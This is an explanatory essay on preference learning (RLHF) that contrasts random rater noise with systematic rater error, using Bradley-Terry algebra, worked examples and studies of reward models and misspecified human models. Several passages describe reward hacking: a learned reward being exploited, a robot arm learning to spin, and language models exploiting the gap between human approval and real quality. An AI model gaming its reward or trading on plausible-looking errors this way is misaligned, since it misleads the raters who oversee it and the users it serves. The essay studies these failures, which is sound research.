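# Systematic Evaluator Error versus Random Noise in Preference Learning

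## How comparisons become a reward, and what is assumed about mistakes

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that are easier to recognise than to define, such as a helpful answer or a well-executed backflip. For language models, the usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters compare answers, and developers fit a scoring function, the learned reward, to those comparisons. They then train the language model further to favour answers with high scores. In some systems, a language model or a checking program replaces the rater. The word "evaluator" covers all three.

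Raters make mistakes, so anyone who fits a reward function to their comparisons needs a model of how those mistakes arise. In the standard model, mistakes are random noise. A rater may get any one comparison wrong, but over many comparisons the better answer wins more often than it loses. Critics argue that many mistakes are systematic. Raters who cannot check an answer tend to favour the one that looks right, so the learned reward includes their shared mistake as if it were something people wanted. The disagreement matters in practice because collecting more comparisons averages out random mistakes but does not correct shared ones.

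### From a comparison to a trained model

A single comparison holds very little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The record contains the question, the two answers and the choice, but it doesn't show whether the rater knew who the president was or merely liked the more careful manner.

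*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early version of the method, used to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on those predictions as its reward. The agent's new behaviour then supplied new clips to compare.

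Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The training set for this step had about 33,000 prompts. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model whose final layer outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of predicting the next word. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used the reward model's scores in place of labels from raters.

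In symbols, the last stage looks for the policy π (the language model, taken as a distribution over answers y to a prompt x) that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the learned reward, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, the model before this stage. The weight τ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Developers include the penalty because the learned reward is only an estimate, and a model far from its starting point may score well by exploiting errors in that estimate.

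Reward models of this type are still the most common, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining, includes a stage that uses one, alongside separate stages for reasoning and coding. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. As Liu and colleagues point out, it uses the same formula for how raters choose, so the same assumption about their mistakes applies.

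### The formula for a choice

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to derive scores from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal reward, the rater picks each with probability one half. With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of being picked, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their points.

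The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the modelled rater picks the better answer. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and the error rate approaches zero as β grows without limit. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), halving β means that a pair raters used to label correctly 90% of the time gets the correct label only 75% of the time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice as using one fixed β for the overall noisiness of the feedback. Comparisons alone cannot determine β, because doubling it and halving every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that estimating β requires some reward already known from another source. They also describe the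 Bradley-Terry model as the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality, in which people choose among any number of options with probabilities proportional to e^(β × reward).

To fit the learned reward, developers minimise the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

with β set to 1. If the current reward function already puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, the loss on that comparison is 0.13; if it puts the chosen answer 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and the fit shifts accordingly. This is logistic regression on reward differences. When the same pair comes up many times, the loss is lowest at the gap for which the predicted win rate equals the observed one. In practice raters usually see a given pair only once, so the network has to pool evidence across answers that resemble each other.

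Christiano and colleagues altered the formula in one respect. They assumed that a rater answers uniformly at random 10% of the time, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

Their reason was that people have a constant chance of error, however large the gap. Under the plain formula, a rater facing a gap of 10 would err less than once in 20,000 comparisons, and nobody who labels clips for hours is that reliable. The change also reduces the effect of a single wrong label on the fit. A wrong label on a gap of 10 adds 10 to the loss under the plain formula and about 3 under the altered one.

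### What the formula rules out

In the Bradley-Terry model, raters err more often when two answers are closer in reward, and nothing else about the answers affects the error rate. If two wrong answers have equal reward, but one is obviously absurd and the other is persuasive, a correct answer beats both equally often under the model. For any β above zero, the better answer also wins more than half of its comparisons with the worse one, however hard it is to recognise.

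Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what this requires. In their reconstruction, each rater perceives an answer's true reward plus a personal bias, and picks the answer with the larger sum. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if, for every pair of answers, the difference between the two biases is drawn from the same standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. The formula therefore allows for biased individuals but excludes a bias that raters share. If most raters credit a confident tone, the difference is no longer centred on zero when they compare a confident answer with a hesitant one.

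Replacing the logistic curve with another common choice does not let the model represent systematic mistakes. Some researchers prefer Thurstone's model, which uses a normal distribution instead of the logistic one, and theoretical work often allows any function that rises with the reward gap and treats the two answers symmetrically. Kaufmann and colleagues show that these conditions force a probability of one half at equal reward. The better answer is therefore still preferred more than half the time, and this remains true with the 10% allowance for random choices by raters. Other work lets β vary between raters or types of question, which changes how reliable a rater is without biasing the mistakes in any direction.

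Few people defend the formula as an accurate description of how people choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process and says it is useful because it provides a simple loss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that noisy rationality omits the systematic ways people depart from optimal choice, such as framing effects and anchoring.

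### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Suppose all the same that the formula holds exactly and that comparisons never run out. The share P of raters who prefer A to B then settles at a definite value. Because σ rises steadily, each share corresponds to one gap and no other, and inverting σ recovers it:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P))

If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, the reward gaps at β = 1 are 1 and 2. A's reward is therefore 3 higher than C's, and A should beat C 95% of the time. Adding gaps in this way puts every answer on a single scale. Only the zero point is arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged.

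Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the general result for tasks with many steps in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The rater compares whole sequences of events, each of which has a return, the total reward along the sequence (later rewards may count for less). Unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible sequence up to one shared constant, but not necessarily how the reward is divided among the steps. Skalse and colleagues call whatever no amount of data from a source can determine the ambiguity of that source. Here, the ambiguity does not affect the choice of behaviour in the same environment, because the optimal policy depends on the reward only through the return and a shared constant does not change it, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

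Raters' mistakes make it possible to infer how much better one output is than another, because people err more often when the gap is small. Raters who never erred would choose A over B every time, whether the gap was tiny or enormous, and their choices would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues caution that the result relies very heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data, and that human behaviour rarely matches such a model perfectly. When raters behave differently from the model, the model is misspecified and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also requires that raters see everything that determines an output's quality.

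### Random and systematic error

A random error is a mistake whose probability does not depend on any property of the outputs other than their true quality. Misplaced clicks are random errors, and so are the mistakes in the Bradley-Terry model. A systematic error is a mistake whose probability depends on some other property of an output, such as how plausible it looks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the typical case of a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

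This distinction is easy to confuse with another in the label-noise literature, between uniform error rates and error rates that vary by item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that error rates in preference data vary because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. But a hard prompt may only move raters' choices closer to chance, which favours neither answer. The ranking of the answers is at risk when the difficulty favours one of them.

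Suppose answer A is correct but plain, answer B is wrong but plausible, the true gap r(A) − r(B) is 1, and β is 1. Raters who behave as the formula describes choose A 73% of the time.

If a fifth of the labels flip at random, A's share becomes 0.8 × 0.7311 + 0.2 × 0.2689 = 0.6387, or 64%, and a developer who inverts σ obtains a gap of about 0.57. The learned reward understates A's lead but keeps the order, as it would for any flip rate below one half. Large gaps shrink the most. A true gap of 5 would come out as 1.36, because no answer can win more than 80% of such labels. More comparisons make the correct order easier to recover. A wins a majority of ten comparisons about seven times in ten, and a majority of a hundred more than 99 times in 100. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers experimental support, as learning followed the same trend when a third of 300,000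 labels differed from their noiseless versions.

Suppose instead that no labels flip, but 60% of raters cannot check the answers and always choose the plausible one. A can now win only among the remaining 40%, so its share is 0.4 × 0.7311 = 0.2924. The fitted gap is ln(0.2924 / 0.7076), about −0.88, which reverses the order. With ten comparisons, A still has a 4% chance of winning a majority by luck. With a hundred, it has almost none, so collecting more data makes the wrong ranking more likely.

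The reversal does not depend on the extreme assumption that these raters always choose B. If they chose B eight times in ten, A would still lose, with 41% of the labels. These raters also don't need to be a majority, because at this gap A falls behind once about 32% of raters always choose B. Even if every competent rater always picked A, A would fall behind once that share passed one half.

The labels for this pair don't reveal the reversal, because competent raters would produce the same labels if B really were better by 0.88. Agreement between raters doesn't rule out a reversal either. Two raters picked at random would agree 54% of the time with random flips and 59% of the time when most cannot check, so the misleading labels are also more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which indicates something about how noisy the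 labels were but doesn't show whether the majority was right.

In the last stage of training, the fitted gap changes how often the model gives each answer. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model starts out giving A and B equally often and τ is 0.5, the true reward would make A 7.4 times as likely as B, and the reward from randomly flipped labels would make it 3.1 times as likely. The reward from raters who mostly cannot check the answers would make B, the wrong answer, 5.9 times as likely as A.

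## The case for treating rater mistakes as noise

Defenders of the noise model claim that a reward fitted as though rater mistakes were noise will usually rank outputs correctly, and that more comparisons will bring it closer to the truth. Simple algebra proves this for mistakes that really are random. Defenders need not believe that people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes.

### Why random flips keep the order

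Let P be the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and suppose that each label then flips with probability ε, whatever the two answers look like. The share of labels in A's favour becomes

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)

Subtracting one half from each side and rearranging gives

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

When ε is between 0 and ½, the factor 1 − 2ε is between 0 and 1, so A's lead over an even split shrinks but keeps its sign. The fitted reward gap is zero at an even split and increases with A's share, so every gap also shrinks and none reverses. The same is true when the evaluator is a checking program that errs at random. At ε = ½ the labels contain no information, and above ½ every order reverses.

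A reward model must give each answer a single score, but the shrunken gaps no longer add up exactly. If the true gaps are 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C, and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the gaps fitted separately to each pair are 0.57 and 0.99. These sum to 1.56, but comparing A with C directly gives 1.22. The model still ranks the answers correctly if every pair comes up equally often, because the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks answers by their average share of wins. Flips pull all these averages towards one half without changing their order.

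The price of noise is more data. The number of comparisons needed to detect A's lead grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so flipping 20% of labels multiplies it by 2.8 and flipping 40% multiplies it by 25. A developer who knows ε can also correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for direct preference optimisation:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(label as given) − ε · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

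This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over the random flips. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%, far from the rate at which the denominator becomes zero.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* extends the argument from ranking answers to training on them. Its theorem assumes a simplified setting where the true rewards of possible answers are drawn independently from a normal distribution. The most that training can gain from M comparisons, while staying within a divergence K of the starting model, grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. The same law holds for noiseless labels and for labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Noise lowers the gain the theorem guarantees for a finite dataset, but the guarantee in the limit is the same.

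### Treating a biased person as a noisy one

The algebra covers only mistakes with no consistent direction, so treating biased people's mistakes as noise needs another argument. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues offered one in their 2023 paper *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They proposed measuring how reliable a person is, using that value as β in the formula, and leaving the bias out of the model.

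Simulated people gave feedback on routes through a grid of coloured cells, where the reward depended on the colours. The robot first estimated β in a calibration phase where it knew the reward, then used that estimate to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. When the simulated people were noisy but unbiased, the fitted β did about as well as the true β, and much better than the usual default of 1 if their feedback was poor.

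Ghosal and colleagues next considered people with systematic biases. Some undervalued later rewards, some judged a route mainly by its most intense moment, and some were optimists who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When the feedback was demonstrations, fitting β improved the inferred reward for the first two biases but not for optimism. They conclude that a noisy-rational model with a fitted β can approximate many known biases, but in their own results, inference with an exact model of the bias often did much better.

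Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks an option whose reward is 2 lower than the alternative's. The formula gives this choice a probability of 12% at β = 1, but less than one in 20,000 at β = 5. A robot that assumes the higher value will nearly rule out the true reward after one such mistake and prefer a reward under which the choice was correct. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with the assumed β whenever the person chooses badly. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β. They therefore advise choosing a low estimate of β. The asymmetry depends on the robot choosing among candidate rewards of fixed scale, as it did here. If a developer fits a reward whose scale is free to vary, setting β too high shrinks the reward but leaves the ranking unchanged.

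The paper also reports a study with seven people, each of whom gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Demonstrations were made deliberately hard with slippery controls, while comparisons were easy. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, and especially when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. It mattered less for comparisons because participants were already close to optimal on them. The study therefore offers little evidence about comparisons that people find hard, which are the ones in dispute. Using one fixed value of β also remains the standard practice.

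### How wrong the model of the rater can be

A noisy-rational model of a biased person is still a wrong model, and the defence needs some assurance that a slightly wrong model produces a slightly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a bound of this kind:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ\* and θ̃ are the parameters of the true and learned rewards. The person behaves according to π\*, but the learner assumes π̃. The KL divergence between π\* and π̃ measures the error in the human model, and halving it halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward.

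The bound assumes that the data single out one best-fitting reward and that both π\* and π̃ are strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that the log-probability of any choice, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Informally, once a rise in some reward has made an action less popular, a further rise cannot make it more popular again. Hong and colleagues consider this condition natural, though they give a simple navigation task that violates it. They also show that without it, tiny adversarial biases can cause very large errors.

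Their experiments support the optimistic reading. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the unknown reward was the pad's position. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed early. The researchers trained a policy to imitate this play, then gradually shifted their assumed model of the player from near-optimal play towards the imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved, and no small error in the model produced a disastrous reward.

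However, a bound on the size of the error does not guarantee that the answers are ranked correctly. In the earlier example, 60% of raters always choose the plausible wrong answer. Suppose the developer knows that the true gap lies between −1 and 1. The KL divergence between these raters and the Bradley-Terry formula is about 0.42, and c is about 0.2. Even if the assumptions hold, the bound allows a squared error of 4.2. This is more than the largest squared error possible within that range, so the bound does not rule out any error, including the reversal that occurs in this example.

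Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a wrong model of how people choose actions still leads to the right behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the actions someone takes. With unlimited data, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find a reward with the correct optimal policies if the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. The exact probabilities don't matter. For a single choice between two answers, the person only has to choose the better one more than half the time. By contrast, a learner that assumes people never err has no tolerance for misspecification.

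The Boltzmann model is robust to less misspecification if the learned reward must rank all policies correctly rather than just identify the best. In that case, it is robust only to a wrong β.

Two years later, the same researchers reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). They replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure of how differently two rewards rank policies, and proved that arbitrarily small changes in observed behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward. This applies to every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including noisy rationality. A slightly wrong discount factor can cause equally large errors.

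They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by squared distance, which can be tiny even when two rewards give opposite rankings. If a true gap of 0.1 is learned as −0.1, the squared error is only 0.04, but the ranking is reversed. They point out that nobody had established whether strong log-concavity typically holds. Their own earlier result about β still stands.

### What happens when labels are swapped

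These results come from grids, games and abstract decision problems. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested language-model feedback directly, using a psychology technique called choice blindness. The experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the alternative, then asks the person to explain the choice.

Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of each worker's pairs, the page that asked for reasons presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Workers missed 182 of these 200 swaps (91%). In 42 of those cases, they justified the swapped answer with details taken from it. One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". In another 69 cases the reasons matched the original choice, which suggests some memory of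 it, and in 71 they were too vague to link to either answer.

The experiment shows that a rater asked to review a reversed label may well endorse it. It does not show that the original choices were wrong, and it differed from ordinary annotation because choices were secretly swapped and workers could see only one answer when giving reasons. Of the fifteen language models that Wu tested as judges, nine nearly always corrected a false account of what they had chosen. But when the experimenter described the choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the median judge changed its choice 91% of the time.

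Wu then measured how many reversed labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) on about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, with 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels swapped at random. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%, and reached chance only at 50%. The average margin, meaning how far the model scored the preferred answer above the other, shrank much sooner, halving with 16.3% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

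The algebra of random flips explains most of this. Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels doesn't change which answer scores higher, so accuracy holds, but any flipping narrows the gap between the scores, so margins shrink immediately. For small gaps the shrinkage factor is about 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped, so margins should halve at 25% corruption, and sooner for large gaps. DeBERTa's margins fit that prediction. Gemma's shrank less than predicted, and Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust. As corruption increased, both models became less confident overall and confident mistakes did not become more common, as one would expect if the labels contained less information but did not favor the wrong answers.

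Other experiments with random labels had similar results. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on ratings from a seven-point scale and replaced some ratings with random ones. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 84% to 80% with a quarter replaced, and to 76% with half replaced. A random rating often favors the right response by chance, so replacing half the ratings reverses only about a fifth of all ratings. When they instead shifted every rating one step up or down, accuracy was still 85%. Afsharrad and colleagues call these shifts systematic, but each was equally likely to go up or down, so they count as random error in the sense used here.

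The result at 50% corruption is harder to reconcile with the idea that noise is harmless. Random swaps at that rate favour neither long nor short answers, yet the reward model ranked answers partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. Even the model trained on the original labels had a slight length bias, with an ordinary correlation of 0.16, and this rose to 0.29 at 30% corruption. The labels at 50% corruption could not have taught the model to prefer length, so the preference must have come from the network or its training. Random errors in the data can therefore lead to a systematic error in the reward, because other tendencies have more influence as the signal weakens.

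*PaTaRM* (2025) suggests the opposite effect at low noise levels. The paper introduces a different kind of reward model, which performed best with 10–20% of labels flipped, supposedly because the noise discouraged reliance on superficial patterns. Wu's length correlations don't support that explanation for standard reward models, since they had already risen to 0.22 at 10% corruption.

Weaker rewards also led to worse choices. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer each reward model scored highest, and measured its quality with the model trained on unaltered labels. At 50% corruption, the selected answers were no better than random ones, although the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of available answers grew. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the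 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The guarantee for random flips does not cover this case, because every label in the targeted group was wrong.

### Where the noise model struggles

A learned reward can rank held-out comparisons accurately and still be a poor guide for training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this with simulated robots and comparisons generated from a known reward. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward ranked 97% of test pairs correctly, but the arm trained on it succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to fold up and spin. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the comparison data, and training pushed the arm to speeds far beyond any in that data.

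Those comparisons contained no added noise. Tien and colleagues then added several kinds, including Bradley-Terry choices with β = 1 and random flips of 10% of labels. Test accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance dropped sharply. A reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy could produce worse behaviour than one that was trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

This is compatible with the algebra, which guarantees the order only among the outputs that raters compare. Training favours outputs unlike those, and small errors in the fit can have large effects there. A defender of the noise model can reply that raters should compare new behaviour as it appears, which they did in the original experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Tien and colleagues explored that remedy only in a preliminary way. Their results still undermine test accuracy as evidence that noise has done no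 harm.

Correcting for noise can also make results worse when the errors are systematic. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with length-dependent flips that make shorter answers appear better. Once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary direct preference optimisation, which makes no correction.

Fitting β has a similar weakness, because it helps only if raters are right more often than wrong on the comparisons that matter. Suppose all true gaps are 1, and raters get 90% of the easy half of the calibration comparisons right but only 30% of the other half, which include a plausible wrong answer. Overall they are right 60% of the time, so the best single β is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. With this value, a developer infers a gap of ln(0.3 / 0.7) / 0.41, or about −2.1, on the second kind of comparison. With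 β left at 1, the inferred gap would be −0.85, so fitting β more than doubles the size of the reversal.

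## The case that plausible mistakes are learned as if they were values

The defence of the noise model works when evaluators still choose the better answer more often than not, despite their mistakes. Critics worry about mistakes that lead evaluators to favour the worse answer. They argue that preference learning cannot distinguish such mistakes from preferences, so the learned reward includes them, and more data only helps the network reproduce them accurately.

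### How plausibility enters the reward

Suppose raters respond both to an answer's quality, r, and to how plausible it looks, p. If λ is the weight they give to plausibility and β is 1, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ([r(A) + λp(A)] − [r(B) + λp(B)])

This is the Bradley-Terry model when λ is zero. A positive λ makes raters' mistakes lean towards the plausible answer, though their choices are still noisy.

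Fitting a reward to these choices matches predicted win rates to observed ones. With unlimited comparisons and a network flexible enough to score every answer separately, the fitted reward gap therefore equals the log-odds of raters' choices, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share who prefer A, whatever their reasons. For these raters, the log-odds equal the difference in r + λp, so the learned reward is r + λp, up to an arbitrary constant.

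A plausible wrong answer B beats a correct answer A whenever

λ(p(B) − p(A)) > r(A) − r(B)

If A is better by 1, B is more plausible by 2, and λ is 0.8, the learned gap is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and raters choose A only 35% of the time. The worse answer is also preferred in the earlier two-answer example, where some raters ignored quality altogether.

Since r + λp is a single score for each answer, the Bradley-Terry formula fits these labels perfectly. The gaps between scores add up exactly, which they would not if random flips had shrunk them. The learned reward predicts new labels from the same raters as well as any model could, so checking it against held-out comparisons would not expose the problem. Training a language model on the reward and asking people whether they like the results may not expose it either. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental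 Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this test relies on human approval just as the training did, so the two tend to fail together.

The derivation also shows that the damage is limited. The learned reward puts B ahead of A only if A's lead in quality is smaller than λ times B's lead in plausibility. The answer with the highest learned reward is therefore worse than the best available answer by at most λ times the range of plausibility among the answers. Most pairs may also keep their correct order. If quality and plausibility vary independently, with normal distributions of equal spread, a λ of 0.8 reverses about 21% of randomly chosen pairs. If plausible answers also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, it reverses about 15%. All the reversals occur in pairs where the worse answer looks more plausible, so a reward that ranks most pairs correctly can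 still be wrong on most of the comparisons where raters need help.

### What a single β can change

A developer who suspects that raters are unreliable can change the assumed β. Fitted gaps are inversely proportional to β, so in the example the gap of −0.6 becomes −1.2 at β = 0.5 and −0.12 at β = 5. Changing β multiplies every gap by the same positive factor, so no choice of β can correct a reversed order.

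The choice of β still affects training, but developers could get the same effect without any theory of raters by adjusting τ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the last stage of training, dividing all rewards by β is equivalent to multiplying τ by β, so assuming β = 5 instead of 1 has the same effect as making the penalty five times as heavy. This weakens the push towards plausible wrong answers and the push towards good answers equally.

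Letting β vary from question to question does not help, because each answer is compared only with other answers to the same question. A negative β would put A back ahead of B, but it would also reverse every pair that raters had judged correctly.

### The argument as its proponents make it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object to noisy rationality because people depart from rationality in "systematic, non-random ways". When a learner assumes noise, they write, "repeated suboptimal actions throw off the inference". If A is truly better by 1, the noise model predicts that A will win 73% of comparisons. Chance can explain a few losses, but not 650 in 1,000. If the model of the rater allows only noise, the learner can account for those losses only by changing its estimate of the reward.

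Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much starker conclusion in *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers from advanced AI that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2022. In one entry, which the essay *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes and asks about, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Compactness matters because a network can learn a simple rule, such as favouring the confident answer, and apply it to answers that no rater has seen. Yudkowsky adds that the best predictor of people's ratings must predict their errors too, and that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised those ratings would kill the people who gave them.

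The derivation above supports the claim about prediction, but it does not establish that the result is lethal. That depends on what the errors are and how far training optimizes for them. Yudkowsky's list is about problems that people are not on course to solve in time, and he does not present this one as insoluble in principle.

A reward model learns from what people approve of, and Casper and colleagues warn that a language model can exploit the difference between approval and desirability. In the notation used here, desirability is r and approval is r + λp. Casper and colleagues class some problems with human feedback as tractable and others as fundamental, meaning that fully solving them would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They consider mistakes from haste or inattention tractable, although raters may share them. For example, raters who must pick text that satisfies certain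 constraints can come to prefer evasive answers. Casper and colleagues argue that people's susceptibility to being misled is a fundamental problem.

One of their examples shows that approval can go wrong even when raters never overvalue an action. Raters always recognise that type A actions are worth 1. Type B actions are worth 10, but raters notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge them to be worth zero. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons and the learned reward ranks it higher, even though raters' average estimate of B is 4. Numerical ratings would get the order right, because their average reflects how much better B is when raters notice its value. But Casper and colleagues caution that people's numerical ratings are often poorly calibrated and less consistent from one rater to another.

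### How wrong a nearly correct model can be

Raters who favour plausible answers may depart a long way from the Bradley-Terry formula. Hong and colleagues, whose reassuring bound requires strong log-concavity, also showed that without this condition even a tiny departure from the assumed model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward parameters. Their result concerns demonstrations in which people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model of the person and any finite set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and under every reward, but whose true reward parameters differ from the inferred ones by at least about half the width of the possible range.

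In one illustration, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The reward depends on a parameter θ. If θ is near 0, low numbers earn more, and if it is near 1, high numbers do. Suppose the only recorded choice is 0.99. A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational will infer that θ is close to 1.

But the person might have a θ close to 0 and follow the noisy-rational formula, except that they are a billion times as likely as it implies to choose a number in a tiny window around 0.99. If that window is a trillionth wide, they choose from it only about 6 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence between their behaviour and the assumed model is about 0.012. Narrowing the window can make the divergence arbitrarily small. Yet numbers in the window are the most likely single choices, so a learner who knew about this quirk would infer from the same record that θ is close to 0. The general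 proof puts such a window around every action in the dataset.

Hong and colleagues doubt, with good reason, that this would happen in practice. The quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions, which the person would hardly ever produce. The construction also has no counterpart in a comparison of two answers, because a choice between two options has no narrow range of actions to which the quirk could be confined. If raters choose A about as often as the formula predicts, the fitted gap will be about right. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for every possible human model, but it is weak evidence about raters. When raters favour plausible answers, large mistakes in the ranking come from large and frequent departures from the formula.

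### What a wrong model costs and a right one gains

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people to measure how much a learner loses by assuming that people are noisily rational. They generated 20 small decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. The simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated belief in their control over events. A robot observed up to 30 of a person's steps and updated its beliefs about the reward by Bayes' rule, using either the correct model of the bias or a noisy-rational model with β = 10.

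The measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to the true reward. A robot that learned nothing and gave all 64 rewards equal probability would score ln 64, or about 4.16. Assuming noisy rationality increased the loss by much more than the loss differed between biases when the robot modelled each correctly. The increase could be so large that the robot would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

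In a grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. Training a reward model leads to the same inference when raters choose a plausible answer because they can't see what is wrong with it.

Some of the loss may come from the choice of β. Chan and colleagues kept it at 10 throughout the comparison, and Ghosal and colleagues later found that overestimating β is especially harmful. Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model of the bias was often enough. A robot given the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality, and so did a robot that modeled the wrong form of short-sightedness.

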